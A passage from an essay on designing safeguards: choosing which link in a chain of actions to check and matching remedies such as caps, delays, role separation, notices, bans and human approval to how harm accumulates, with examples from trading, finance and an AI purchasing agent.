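These considerations often favour a late link, because fewer people have an ordinary reason to go that far. But late links leave people less time than earlier ones to notice a mistake and try something else. In the nuclear model, a missile from a nearby submarine may leave leaders almost no time to decide, so a safeguard that requires them to investigate can't work there.

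Reversibility matters for the same reason. A company can correct a draft email but not one an agent has already sent to a stranger, so the last reversible step is a natural place for a check. The safeguard should preferably be reversible too. A mistaken five-second pause in trading does little harm, but a mistaken ban on a line of research might hold it back for years.

A link that does very badly on one of these points can't make up for it on the others. A ban that sacrifices little is still useless if nobody can see who breaks it, and even a perfectly visible link is no help if the warning comes after the harm.

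### Matching the remedy to the mechanism

After choosing a link, people still have to decide on a remedy, and the best one depends on how the harm builds up.

| Means | Mechanism it suits | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Cap | Accumulation | The purchasing agent with a daily limit of $250 |
| Delay | Accumulation in which each step sets off the next | The pause in futures trading on 6 May 2010 |
| Separation of roles | Combination by one person | The clerk with three permissions |
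| Notice | Combination that an observer may misread | American and Soviet notices of missile launches |
| Ban | Combination that includes a step few people need | Simulated attacks on ships at sea |
| Approval | Baseline drift | The insurer whose reviewer sees only a summary of summaries |

A cap would not stop the clerk, who needs to approve only one false invoice, and separating roles would not help the victims of Parfit's torturers.

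Delay doesn't stop a patient planner, and it can backfire, as it may have done in China in 2016. Notice leaves everyone free to act and requires little of them, so it is often the easiest remedy to agree on. But it helps only if the danger comes from a misunderstanding, so it won't stop a state that is taking territory one reef at a time and doesn't mind if its rival knows.

Approval is the most flexible remedy because a person can consider things that no rule covers. To catch baseline drift, though, that person needs to see the starting point, such as the insurer's original application. A cap with a fixed baseline takes less effort than approval, but it works only if the drift can be measured.

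Approval also tends to become less reliable the more often it is required. If one request in a thousand is harmful, as with the changes to bank details, a reviewer may approve hundreds without finding anything wrong, and will be tempted to stop checking. Approval works better for links that are used rarely than for those used often, unless software can pick out the few requests that need a person's attention.

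The timing of a control matters as well as its type, as the insurer showed by checking an applicant's losses too early. A company that pays thousands of invoices a day could let software enforce the caps and ask a person to approve only new suppliers and changes to suppliers' bank details, as long as the approval comes before the money leaves.
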